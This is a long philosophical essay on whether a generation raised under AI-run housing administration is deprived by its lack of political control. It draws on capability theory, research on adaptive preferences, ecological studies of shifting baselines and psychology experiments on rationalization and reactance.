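Nussbaum argues that some things matter to a human life whether or not the person wants them. She holds that anyone who defends universal norms must treat some objects of desire as more central than others, and that a wise defender will also regard some existing preferences as bad bases for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The last includes material control, such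 as property and work, and the ability to affect political institutions through participation, free speech and organisation. According to Robeyns, Nussbaum counts people's preferences as adaptive when they do not want items on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their desires.

One of Nussbaum's examples is close to Nadia's case because the people in it had not known anything better. Women in a poor part of India did not protest against their bad living conditions until a consciousness-raising programme reached them. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Nussbaum thinks the programme did them good, even though it made them worse off if satisfaction is the only measure.

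But the women may have preferred clean water all along and only needed to hear that they could get it. If so, they lacked information, and there was nothing wrong with their preferences. The two explanations lead to different predictions about Nadia. If she would ask for a say in the housing rules as soon as she learned that residents of a neighbouring city had one, her present contentment is mostly due to a lack of information. If she visited that city, understood how it worked and still did not care, she would count as deprived only under a theory like Nussbaum's.

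Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She had no conception of it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left, and later helped other battered women report their cases to the police. She had lacked the idea that she could object, and Nadia may lack the same idea about the housing rules. But Vasanti was in pain, and the village women needed clean water. An outsider could recognise both harms without first deciding whether political control is part of a good life.

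### Whether Nadia is deprived

Suppose Nadia is healthy, comfortably off and safe, and the AI system allocates flats more fairly than the old housing office did. She can vote, speak freely and join a party, but these rights don't give her the political capability they are supposed to give her over the three services. By Nussbaum's list she lacks something, though it is hard to say how much. If people still control the police, taxes and everything else, she may have enough political control overall. If AI systems ran every public institution in the same way, it would be much clearer that she lacks a capability on the list.

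#### Participation as valuable in itself

Sen's distinction between well-being and agency is one way to explain why this could matter even if Nadia's life goes well. People have goals besides their own well-being, so someone can do well and still achieve little of what she values. Sen warns development economists against treating women as "patients" who need help, when they are also agents who can change their situation. Nadia is treated very well, but as a patient in this sense. If participation is valuable in itself, she would lack something even if the system never made a mistake, just as an adult whose guardian always chose her job and home wisely could still complain that she should have made those choices herself.

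This answer has two difficulties. First, Nadia has no goals for housing policy, so nothing obviously frustrates her agency. Sen does include goals that people would value pursuing if they could think and act freely, but then somebody has to work out what those would be. Second, the comparison with a guardian exaggerates her loss. The guardian takes away nearly all of one person's control over her own life, while a voter in a city of 200,000 only ever had a tiny share of control over housing. Someone who values participation for its own sake probably has to say that what Nadia lacks is membership of a self-governing public. That is plausibly valuable, but the residents can have it only together, and it is harder to show that its absence makes any one of them worse off.

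#### Participation as valuable for its results

One could instead value human control only for what it produces, such as better rules and quicker correction of mistakes. If the AI system produces the same results or better ones, Nadia has lost nothing. But the results have to include what happens when something goes wrong. Let p be the yearly chance that a serious fault appears in the rules, L the harm it does in each year that it lasts, and T the number of years before someone corrects it. If control shortens this time from T₀ to T₁, its expected value per year is roughly

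p × L × (T₀ − T₁).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year and does the residents 100 units of harm for each year it lasts. Residents with control would correct it in 2 years, and residents without control would need 20. Control is then worth 0.01 × 100 × 18 = 18 units a year. Giving it up for the AI system's better service is a bad bargain if that service is worth 10 units a year and a good one if it is worth 30. If the system were certain never to go wrong, control would be worth nothing on this view.

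In the real world, then, Nadia could have reason to want control even if she does not value it for its own sake. But the estimate assumes that residents can recognise a fault. If they have no idea what good housing rules look like, giving the council its powers back would do little to shorten T. So anyone who values control for its results must also care whether Nadia's generation learns enough to use it.

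#### Whether people can adapt to having no control

The philosopher Hugh Breakey suggests how evidence could inform the disagreement. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), he observes that people can adjust their desires to many grim circumstances, but that widespread powerlessness seems to produce learned helplessness instead. People who learn that nothing they do makes a difference become passive and resigned without becoming happy. Breakey takes this as a hint that control over some parts of one's life may be a need that adaptation cannot remove, and he thinks the limits of adaptation could help separate needs from wants.

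Breakey's criterion would suggest that political control is a need, and that Nadia is deprived without it, if people who grew up under AI-run institutions were passive and unhappy in ways that better services did not relieve. It would suggest the opposite if they were lively, ambitious and simply uninterested in housing rules. The second outcome seems quite possible for Nadia, because she still controls much of her private life, and the need Breakey describes may not extend to collective decisions. Someone who values participation in itself would probably not accept the criterion anyway, since people might adapt to losing something valuable.

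### The objection from paternalism

It may seem arrogant to tell a healthy, contented woman that she is deprived because her life does not match a philosopher's list. Nussbaum admits that her list includes many things that women have not wanted. Her main reply is that the political goal is capability, not functioning. A government should ensure that people can vote and organise, but should not make them do so. By the same reasoning, the city could restore the council's power over housing and leave Nadia free to ignore every election.

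This reply works less well for collective control than for most other things on the list. A school that teaches everyone to read does not harm the people who never open a book. But to control the housing rules again, the council would have to pay officers who understand them, and it might have to accept simpler rules and slower decisions. A family waiting for a flat would bear part of the burden of providing an opportunity it might never want to use. Nussbaum could still argue that the opportunity justifies the burden, but she would have to accept that some people bear it.

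Another problem is who should write the list. Robeyns points out that if a group chooses the relevant capabilities democratically, members whom society has taught to have low aspirations may leave out things they could achieve. Neither Nadia's generation nor Ruth's can settle the matter just by reporting what it considers normal. Nadia's generation might leave out political control over public services. If Ruth's generation included it, Nadia could reasonably object that Ruth had done so because she grew up with it.

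### Khader and Barnes on calling a preference adaptive

Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences but tries to use it without treating the people who have them as incapable of choosing. Her 2011 definition, which Robeyns quotes, has three conditions. A person's preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that were not conducive to that flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it under better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and basic, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the details.

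Nadia's preference probably does not meet this definition. She grew up with enough food, a secure home and a good school, so she seems to have formed it in favourable conditions. Her indifference to the housing rules is inconsistent with basic flourishing only if basic flourishing requires a share in political control, and people disagree about whether it does. Khader's account would apply more easily if the system began to treat some residents badly and they accepted that too.

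Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make when they look for adaptive preferences, and someone like Ruth could make all of them about Nadia:

- *They mistake an outside constraint for a psychological one.* Ruth might think that Nadia does not care about the rules, when Nadia has noticed that the appeals register never changes anything and has sensibly stopped writing to it.
- *They overlook a trade-off.* Nadia might like some influence but prefer a quick decision and a free evening.
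- *They fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing.* Nadia might put into music or a sports club the energy that Ruth put into local politics.

Khader recommends that anyone who suspects an adaptive preference first talk with the people concerned to find out how the preference affects their flourishing. If they still suspect one, they should work out with those people what to do about it. In the city, this would mean asking residents what they know about the rules and what they would do with more influence, before anyone decided they needed their consciousness raised. The residents might also persuade the questioner that nothing was wrong.

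The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a more basic worry in her work on disability. Many disabled people say they are content and do not want a cure. Non-disabled people sometimes dismiss this as adaptation, but Barnes objects that doing so assumes that being disabled is bad for a person, which is what these disabled people dispute. Without independent evidence of harm, one could dismiss anybody's contentment with an unusual life in the same way.

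Someone could make the same mistake with Nadia by assuming that life without human control is bad, concluding that her contentment must be adaptive, and then discounting it as evidence that such a life can be good. But the comparison with disabled people is imperfect. Many of them became disabled as adults and so know both kinds of life, and those who were born disabled live among people who are not. Nadia may know nobody under seventy who remembers a council that could change the rules. Her testimony is good evidence about what life under the system is like, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with life under human control.

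### Adapting to limits that cannot change

Breakey argues that adapting to what one cannot have is often wise. He calls this "Hellenistic Adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, who taught that happiness depends on having desires one can satisfy. A person who wants the impossible faces disappointment, worry, the discomfort of wanting itself, and conflict with her other aims. Breakey's wise fox stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach, without persuading himself that they are sour. Nussbaum partly agrees, since she grants that children are better off when they give up wanting to fly.

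A preference can still matter even if it has a bad origin. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and anyone who stopped her from playing would harm her. Similarly, taking the system away could harm the city's residents even if they came to like it for bad reasons.

Ruth could defend herself this way. Nadia's case fits less well, because Breakey requires that a person be aware, at least on some level, that she is failing to get what she wants, and Nadia never tried.

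The defence also depends on the limit being fixed. Children's inability to fly is fixed, but people made the decisions that left the council powerless and might still reverse them. No resident could restore the council's power by herself, so it is reasonable for each of them to stop wanting it. But if they all do, a limit they could have removed together may become permanent. Breakey advises caution about giving adaptive preferences certain roles in politics, even where they are a good guide for the person who has them. Nadia may be right to live contentedly under the system, but the city could still be wrong to treat her contentment as a reason never to reconsider it.

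## Field studies of shifting baselines in ecology

Nadia never gave up wanting a say in the housing rules, and she may not know that residents once had one. Ecologists have studied this kind of ignorance since the 1990s, mostly by interviewing people who fish. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named it in 1995 in a short essay about his own colleagues, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and took those as normal. A fishery could lose most of its fish in this way while each generation recorded only part of the decline. Many modern stock assessments correct for this by including historical catches.

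People who fish for fun can shift their baselines too. Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, showed photographs from a study by Loren McClenachan of anglers at Key West, Florida, posing with their trophies in 1956, in the 1980s and in 2007. The fish get much smaller, but Pauly remarks that the anglers of the 1980s are "still happy and proud". They no doubt enjoyed their day out, but anyone assessing the reef would have to judge by the fish rather than by the anglers' happiness.

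### Two kinds of amnesia and how to prove them

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, young people do not know about earlier conditions because nobody passes the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people forget conditions they lived through and come to believe that things were always as they are now. Nadia may have generational amnesia. Ruth would have personal amnesia if she said, fifteen years after the vote, that the council had never really decided who got a flat.

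*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (2025) describes two other ways people can misjudge a change, called change blindness and memory illusion. Change blindness is a failure to notice a change, and memory illusion is a false recollection that can distort when a change happened, how large it was or what kind it was. For example, Ruth might remember voting to give up the council's power, although the plan she voted for left that power in place.

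Differences between older and younger people's accounts do not prove either form of amnesia, because the older people may be nostalgic. Papworth and colleagues therefore set two conditions. A record independent of the people interviewed must show that the environment changed, and the changes people perceive must fit that record. If older people then describe more of the change than younger people do, generational amnesia is a likely explanation. Personal amnesia is a likely explanation if people who lived through the change say that nothing happened. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), which announced the research, includes a warning that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

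### What young fishers do not know

Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, questioned 108 Mexican fishers from three generations in a region where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. Compared with young fishers, old fishers listed five times as many species that had once been plentiful and had since declined, and four times as many depleted fishing grounds. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

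Part of this gap is unavoidable, since someone who has fished for fifty years has had more time to watch a species decline and more chances to land a record catch. The better evidence for generational amnesia is that few of the young fishers realised large species had ever been common, although people who remembered them were still alive. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* compared answers about a fixed period, the years since 1970, and older fishers still tended to report a larger relative decline.

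Young people can also see the present accurately but misunderstand how it came about. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73% of the older beach-seine fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil regarded one species of shark as overexploited. Beginners knew that the shark was rare but thought it was naturally rare. Nadia could likewise know that councillors never change the housing rules but suppose that such rules are just not something councillors change.

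Until recently, the Yangtze had a river dolphin, the baiji, and a paddlefish that could grow to seven metres. Fishers landed about 25 tonnes of paddlefish a year in the 1970s, but catches collapsed from the 1980s, and a 2006 survey of the baiji's whole range found none. In 2008, Turvey, Barrett and colleagues interviewed fishers about both species for *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities* (2010). According to Turvey's *Cultural Memory of Recent Extinctions*, the team spoke to 599 people aged 22 to 90 in 27 communities, prompting them with photographs, local names and descriptions.

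| Fishers | Had never heard of the baiji | Had never heard of the paddlefish |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 33.8% |
| Started fishing in the 1980s or later | 15.6% | 56.8% |
| Started fishing in the 1990s or later | 19.2% | 67.0% |

Turvey told Mongabay (*Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten*, 2010) that old men would explain how to catch a paddlefish while a fisher of thirty or forty, sitting a couple of metres away, had no idea what they were talking about. So Ruth could live next door to Nadia for years without Nadia learning what the council used to do. But fishers of all ages knew that the river was in a bad way, even if they no longer knew about particular animals. Nadia might have a vague sense that politics used to matter more without knowing that a councillor could once get a housing rule reversed.

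The baiji was probably better known than the paddlefish because of publicity. Among fishers who had heard of the dolphin but never seen it, 60.8% had learned of it from sources such as television and posters, and 47.6% from people in their community. For the paddlefish, which had no publicity campaign, the figures were 19.6% and 80.4%. A school lesson on how the city used to allocate flats might therefore teach Nadia's generation more about the old system than living among people who remember it.

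Turvey and other colleagues found a similar pattern on the island of Hainan in 2015. They asked 709 villagers whether they knew of any animals that had disappeared locally. Only 20 named any, and just one person named an animal that had really disappeared from the whole area, the tiger. Nobody mentioned the wolves or wild dogs that had survived there into the mid-twentieth century. Villagers were more likely to know folktales about gibbons where the animals still survived or had died out recently, and more likely to offer practical facts, such as how to hunt them, where they had been gone for decades. If institutions are similar, Nadia might know where the old housing office was long after everyone had forgotten the story of the residents who got a rule overturned.

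Such rapid forgetting may not be universal. Turvey suggests that it may have resulted from upheavals that disrupted traditional communities across China in the past century. By contrast, some Aboriginal Australian stories seem to describe a rise in sea level more than seven thousand years ago. Pew's *To Help Save Atlantic Goliath Grouper, Researchers Turn to Local Fishers* (2025) quotes a 24-year-old Mexican fisher who rarely sees the fish himself, but has heard from others that "there were lots of them" and that people used to catch them with a sack.

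### When the unusual stops being worth mentioning

Researchers disagree about when in life a baseline forms. The psychologist Peter Kahn believes it forms early. His *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026) describes how each generation bases its idea of a normal natural world on what it experiences in childhood, and so accepts a more impoverished world than the last. If this also applies to institutions, Nadia would have her standard before she was old enough to vote, and Ruth would keep hers for life.

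Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that adults can adjust to unusual temperatures within a few years. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They then tested whether people commented less on an unusual temperature if their county had recently had several years of it. People treated the temperatures of two to eight years earlier as normal. In the coldest weeks, unusual cold no longer prompted extra comment after more than five years of similar cold.

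People may have stopped commenting on the cold because it no longer bothered them, or because it still bothered them but no longer surprised them. To find out which, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still worsened the mood of these tweets after five to ten years of exposure, even though people had stopped commenting on the weather.

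Nobody asked the Twitter users what they remembered, so this is not quite personal amnesia in Papworth's sense. A man in Minnesota might recall milder winters and still see no point in tweeting about another cold week. The results are therefore compatible with Kahn's view, since what people find worth mentioning can change faster than their idea of what is normal. For the city, they suggest that the number of complaints is a poor guide to how Ruth feels. She could stop talking about the council's powerlessness within a few years and still mind it. But losing a say in housing rules may bother people only when they think about it, whereas cold is unpleasant either way.

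Sudden changes might be easier to notice. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey in which 1,605 people compared the weather of 2022 with that of earlier years. Each record-breaking day was associated with a rise of about 0.008 points on a five-point scale of perceived daytime heat, but record days had no detectable effect on belief in climate change. Similarly, a scandalous decision by the city's system might get residents talking about it without making them ask who can change the rules.

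### How common shifted baselines are

In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues still thought there was little empirical evidence for the syndrome. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) found considerably more, partly because it included many surveys in which farmers described changes in the climate. The review covers 73 studies with 77 measures of what people of different ages perceived.

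| Subject | Older people had the higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people had the higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Natural resource depletion | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Biodiversity loss | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 55 | 13 | 9 |

Soga and Gaston leave out the 13 unclear results and report that older people had the higher baseline in 86% of the rest, which is 71% of all 77 measures. Both figures are well above what chance would produce, but the method counts only the direction of each result, not its size. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived a decline in water quality and availability was more than 70% lower among the young than among the old. Other studies found almost no difference between generations.

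The underlying studies are also fairly weak. They scored an average of 2.0 on a five-point quality scale, only half considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the result, and none compared the people who answered with those who did not. Soga and Gaston suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no effect of age never published. They also counted studies that asked how much people thought the environment had changed, which they concede is an indirect measure. Older people could report more change just because they have lived through more of it. The review makes a good case that the young often have lower baselines, but its results can't be used to predict how much lower they would be in a new setting.

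### A slow decline in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that human influence over a society's institutions falls by 3% a year. After *t* years the share left is 0.97^*t*, or 47% after 25 years and 10% after 75. Suppose also that each generation lasts 25 years and judges the change only from its own starting point.

| Generation | Influence at its start | Influence at its end | Loss it sees | Total loss since the decline began |
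|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| Second | 47% | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| Third | 22% | 10% | 53% | 90% |

The third generation sees no more loss than the first, although it starts with only a fifth as much influence. Someone who remembers *m* years sees a fall of 1 − 0.97^*m*. With a memory of five years, roughly the middle of the range that Moore and colleagues found for weather, the fall is only 14%, whether the person lives near the beginning of the decline or near the end. If people object only to the loss they can see, their objections don't grow as the decline continues.

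The result depends on the shape of the decline. If influence instead fell by a constant 1.2 percentage points a year, it would still reach 10% after 75 years, but the three generations would see losses of 30%, 43% and 75%, and the last would have the most reason to object. In the city, by contrast, the council had already lost control of the three services by year ten, so Nadia, born twenty years later, would see no decline.

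### From fish to institutions

The 3% in this example is more of an invention than a similar figure for a fishery would be, because researchers can count fish, but human control has no agreed unit. Kulveit and colleagues concede that reference points are missing. That makes it difficult to meet Papworth's first condition, an independent record of the change. Counting how often the council amends a rule helps, but a council that has full control and likes the rules will also make few amendments. A useful record would have to include what councillors tried to change and what happened.

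The law creates another difficulty that ecologists do not face. Under the city's statutes, the council can still change any housing rule, so if Nadia looks them up, she may conclude that nothing has been lost. Young fishers on the Yangtze have no equivalent document stating that the river is still full of paddlefish.

It is also uncertain whether residents would forget faster or more slowly than fishers. About four-fifths of the measures in Soga and Gaston's review came from people such as fishers and farmers, who deal with nature nearly every day. A resident may apply for a flat once in ten years, and so has fewer chances to notice a change. But residents can consult the city's newspapers and minutes, and perhaps compare the city with neighbours that still run their own services.

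A more important limit is that a shifted baseline need not involve any change in values. In their earlier *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston attribute it to a lack of experience, memory or knowledge of past conditions. The beginner in Brazil who thinks the shark is naturally rare may care about sharks as much as the older fishers do, and might be upset to see their old catches. An adaptive preference of the kind Elster describes could persist even after someone learns what the past was like. The two can occur together, but Nadia's reaction to learning about the old council would help to tell them apart. The field studies provide good evidence that she may not know what the council used to do, but very little about whether she would mind.

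Baselines also shift after improvements. People who grow up with vaccines tend not to realize how frightening the diseases were, and may see little point in the vaccines. Nadia has never waited for a stalled housing list to move, so she may take quick decisions for granted and be more irritated by the system's faults than Ruth is. The handover improved services but took away people's control, and Nadia would be unaware of both changes. We therefore cannot predict from shifted baselines alone that the successor generation will be content. The existing studies cannot show which effect would be stronger, because nearly all concern environments that were getting worse.

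### Recovering a lost baseline

Ecologists have several ways to find out what people have forgotten, and most of these methods have some equivalent for institutions. One is to read what earlier observers wrote. Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) recommends that anyone who manages a marine ecosystem first review the reports of early travellers. Turvey mentions the gazetteers of imperial China, which officials used as handover documents and which sometimes recorded animals that had vanished from a region. The city's housing officers could write something similar before they retire, explaining which rules councillors had changed and why, and when an officer would bend one.

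But written records can also have shifted baselines. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (2026) compared centuries of written reports with natural records. How severe an event seemed to its chroniclers depended partly on similar earlier events. They also tended to record anomalies and leave out what was normal. Council archives probably have the same bias. Nadia would find the corruption inquiry and the angry public meeting, but not the thousands of cases in which an officer listened to a family and sensibly made an exception, so the archive could make human control look worse than it was.

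Natural traces avoid this problem because nobody produced them to describe the past. National Wildlife Federation's *The New Normal Is Already a Loss* (2025) lists sediment cores, pollen and tree rings as examples. In New Zealand, people had thought certain snapper nurseries were healthy and were puzzled to find no young snapper in them. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) used traces of the fish's past behaviour to show that snapper had moved from estuaries to saltier water as the estuaries deteriorated. The city's closest equivalent is its old case files, from which a researcher could reconstruct how often officers made exceptions and how often an appeal led to a new rule.

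Recording a baseline at the time is easier than reconstructing it later. Fishing crews note their catches in logbooks as they make them, and the city could likewise log every attempt to change a rule. The log would need to start before the handover, or it would cover only the period when the council was already losing control. Someone other than the system's operator should keep it, since the people checking the system would otherwise depend on the system for their evidence.

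Ecologists can also compare a fished area with one where fishing is banned. But the value of a protected area depends on the baseline its managers choose. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025) describes the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 a British government agency based its restoration goals for the area on the previous ten years of data, ignoring two centuries of loss.

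The city could do the equivalent by leaving housing in one district to human officers, under a council with the power to change their rules. Nadia could then see how human-run housing works, and some people would keep the skills to run it. The city would have to start early, while experienced officers were still available, and families in the district might wait longer for a flat. The district would also be an imperfect guide to the past. By the time Nadia grew up, a small human-run office surrounded by AI-run ones might struggle to recruit good staff and look worse than the old housing office did.

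## Experiments on how people take to restrictions and how much they value control

Experiments can give better evidence than field studies on whether Nadia would want a say, because researchers can describe a restriction to only some people and then compare what the two groups want.

Psychologists have long run two kinds of experiments on how people respond to restrictions, with opposite results. In one, people rationalize, meaning they come to judge a situation more favourably because it is in place or unavoidable. In the other, people show reactance, meaning they resent losing a freedom and want it more than before. In a 1966 reactance experiment cited in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), people who were offered a record as a gift rated one of the records as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it.

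### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin and colleagues suspected that the results differed because people can get around some restrictions but not others. For example, someone who can't have a particular record as a gift can still buy it in a shop. Most experiments on rationalization instead concern things that have already happened or certainly will.

To test this, they asked 76 undergraduates about lower speed limits in cities. All the students read that experts thought lower limits would improve safety, and a control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

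The table gives standardised regression coefficients. A positive number means that students liked the lower limits more than the control group did.

| Students | Law certain | Law uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.26 (p = .04) | −0.18 (p = .06) |
| Frequent drivers | +0.41 (p = .02) | −0.40 (p = .02) |
| Infrequent drivers | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

Each group had only about 25 students, so these estimates are rough, and the result for all students under the uncertain law narrowly misses the usual threshold of significance. But the pattern is clear among frequent drivers, where Laurin and colleagues had predicted it would be strongest. They think people have no motive to defend a freedom they don't use, or to reconcile themselves to a restriction that doesn't affect them.

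The students might have inferred that a law was good because it had already passed. A second study, of 258 people in the United States, tested this explanation with a ban on using a phone while driving. Half read about a ban in the United States and half about the same ban in India, so both groups had the same information about its merits. Those who expected a definite ban at home thought it less important to be able to use a phone while driving than those who read about a definite ban in India. The difference was reversed when the ban was uncertain. The interaction between the ban's location and its certainty works out at a partial eta squared of about 0.09, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

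Laurin explains both reactions by what would be useful to the person, in Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*. If she cannot beat the restriction, she is better off giving up. If she has a chance, wanting the freedom more will motivate her to fight for it. In a simple version of this idea, a fight is worthwhile when

q × B > K,

where q is the chance that it succeeds, B is what the freedom is worth and K is what the fight costs. With invented values of B = 100 and K = 5, any chance above 5% is enough. This fits another result from the phone study, which included two uncertain bans. People reacted about as strongly when officials had only a small chance of voting the ban down as when they had a reasonable one. But the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

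The account therefore predicts that people will accept a handover more readily the more final it looks. In the city's first year, the council can still switch the system off, so residents who dislike the handover have a reason to fight it. By year ten, they can see that nothing they try will work, so they may become content and decide that they never cared much about housing rules. A city that hands over power in small, reversible steps, as Chin and colleagues recommend, may also hear more complaints than one that hands it over all at once, some of them only because residents still think complaining could work.

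Laurin and colleagues add that what people believe about a restriction may matter more than its legal status. The city's law still allows the council to reverse the handover, but this would encourage resistance only among residents who believed the council could do so. They also expect that people would not rationalize some restrictions, however final, such as a government suddenly announcing that it would arrange all marriages.

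People also have to notice a restriction before they react against it. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. Ruth voted for quicker decisions on flats and school places. If nobody told her that she was giving up a say in the rules, she may not have noticed a restriction to react against.

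### Before and after a change takes effect

The speed limits and phone bans were hypothetical. Laurin later studied real changes in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), on the theory that people feel more stuck with something once it has actually begun. Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three studies:

- *A ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco.* People who answered a survey on the Tuesday after it began were more positive about it than people who answered on the Tuesday before.
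- *A smoking ban in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario.* Smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in these places, and later made the estimate again. Those who answered the second time after the ban had begun gave a lower figure for their earlier smoking there. Those who answered just before it began did not.
- *Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017.* Americans gave their views of his presidency twice beforehand and once in the three days afterwards. Their views became more favourable after he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the ceremony.

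The San Francisco result is the weakest of the three, because different people answered before and after the ban and Laurin had recruited them through Facebook advertisements. The inauguration study followed the same people and was preregistered, meaning that Laurin had published her plan of analysis in advance. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the study surveyed 621 people and that the shift appeared whether or not they said they had recently learned anything that changed their opinion of Trump. That makes it less likely that they had just found him better than expected. But a new president may enjoy goodwill in his first days for other reasons, and three days is too short to show whether the change lasted.

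The Ontario study may be the most relevant to a successor generation because it concerns memory. The 248 smokers seem to have revised their memories so that the ban seemed to take less away from them. Ruth could likewise come to remember that she hardly ever contacted her councillor, though she used to write to him every few months. This would be a form of personal amnesia. If she passed the revised version on to Callum and Nadia, they would learn from an eyewitness that there had been little to lose.

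A larger project found a similar decline in resistance but explained it differently. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) combined existing surveys of 49,674 people with six preregistered experiments on 4,629 people. Reactance was stronger towards planned government policies than towards those already in force. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat-belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands, according to Becker's (2025) account for the Technical University of Munich. In the experiments, people in Britain and Germany gave their views on measures such as a vaccine mandate and a tax on meat. The researchers told half of them that the measure was about to begin and the rest that it had been in force for a year.

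The second half had not lived under the measure for a year, so getting used to it cannot explain their milder reaction. Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Before a policy starts, people concentrate on what they personally will lose in the transition. Once it is in place, they think less about those losses and more about what society gains. Emphasising the gains in advance also reduced the initial reactance.

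How much weight Ruth's later approval deserves depends on which explanation is right. If she approves because she feels stuck, her approval is not a judgement on the system's merits. If she first overestimated the inconvenience of a new system and now sees its benefits, her later judgement may be better than her earlier one. But people who have stopped thinking about a loss have not necessarily weighed it, and the experiments do not show which judgement is more accurate.

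The attention account may even predict the opposite for the city. Smoking bans and speed limits take some freedom from individuals to benefit the public, whereas the handover gives individuals quick decisions but takes control over the rules away from the public. If people's attention moves from private effects to public ones after a change, residents might become more aware of what they had lost. That would depend on whether they could see the loss, which would be harder while the council still met and voted every month.

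### Approval of whatever exists

Rationalization and reactance occur only when people feel a restriction. Nadia has never felt this one, so she resembles the infrequent drivers, whose opinions did not change. If she approves of the system, it may be for another reason, such as a general tendency to treat whatever exists as right.

The psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues named one form of this tendency "injunctification" in 2009. It means coming to see the current state of affairs as the most desirable one because one is motivated to justify one's society. *Women and (dis)interest in government* (Friesen, 2009) tested the idea on 64 female undergraduates. The experiment strengthened this motive in some of them, and the students read that there were either many or few women in federal politics. Among students with the stronger motive, those who read that there were many women expressed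 more egalitarian attitudes. The same process could therefore support either an equal or an unequal arrangement, depending on which is in place.

Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall proposed a simpler tendency that needs no such motive. In their view, people treat a thing's existence as a first reason to think it good, and they think better of it the longer it has existed. *Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, reports their concern that age may confer legitimacy even on practices such as torture. By the time Nadia votes, the AI system will have run housing for nearly fifty years, and the bias that once favoured the old housing office will favour the system.

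Tworek and Cimpian trace part of the tendency to the way people explain things, so it need not come from wanting to feel better about the world. Nadia might ask why an AI system sets the housing rules, conclude that such rules are too complicated for people, and infer that an AI system ought to set them. The real explanation includes a referendum and a council that did not replace its retiring officers, but she wouldn't think of it without knowing some history.

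Approval of this kind makes contentment weaker evidence that the rules are good. Suppose that 80% of residents would be content under good rules and 40% under bad ones if they judged the rules only on their merits. An observer who thought good and bad rules equally likely, and then met a contented resident, would be 67% confident that the rules were good. If familiarity made half of the discontented people in each case content, the figures would rise to 90% and 70%, and the observer would be only 56% confident. These numbers are invented, and the experiments do not show how large the effect would be over a lifetime.

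*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports two studies in which people who resist change showed a bias towards long-standing or common things, while people who accept change rated such things less favourably. Some of Nadia's contemporaries might therefore dislike the system because it is old. They would not necessarily want human control back, and might prefer a newer AI system.

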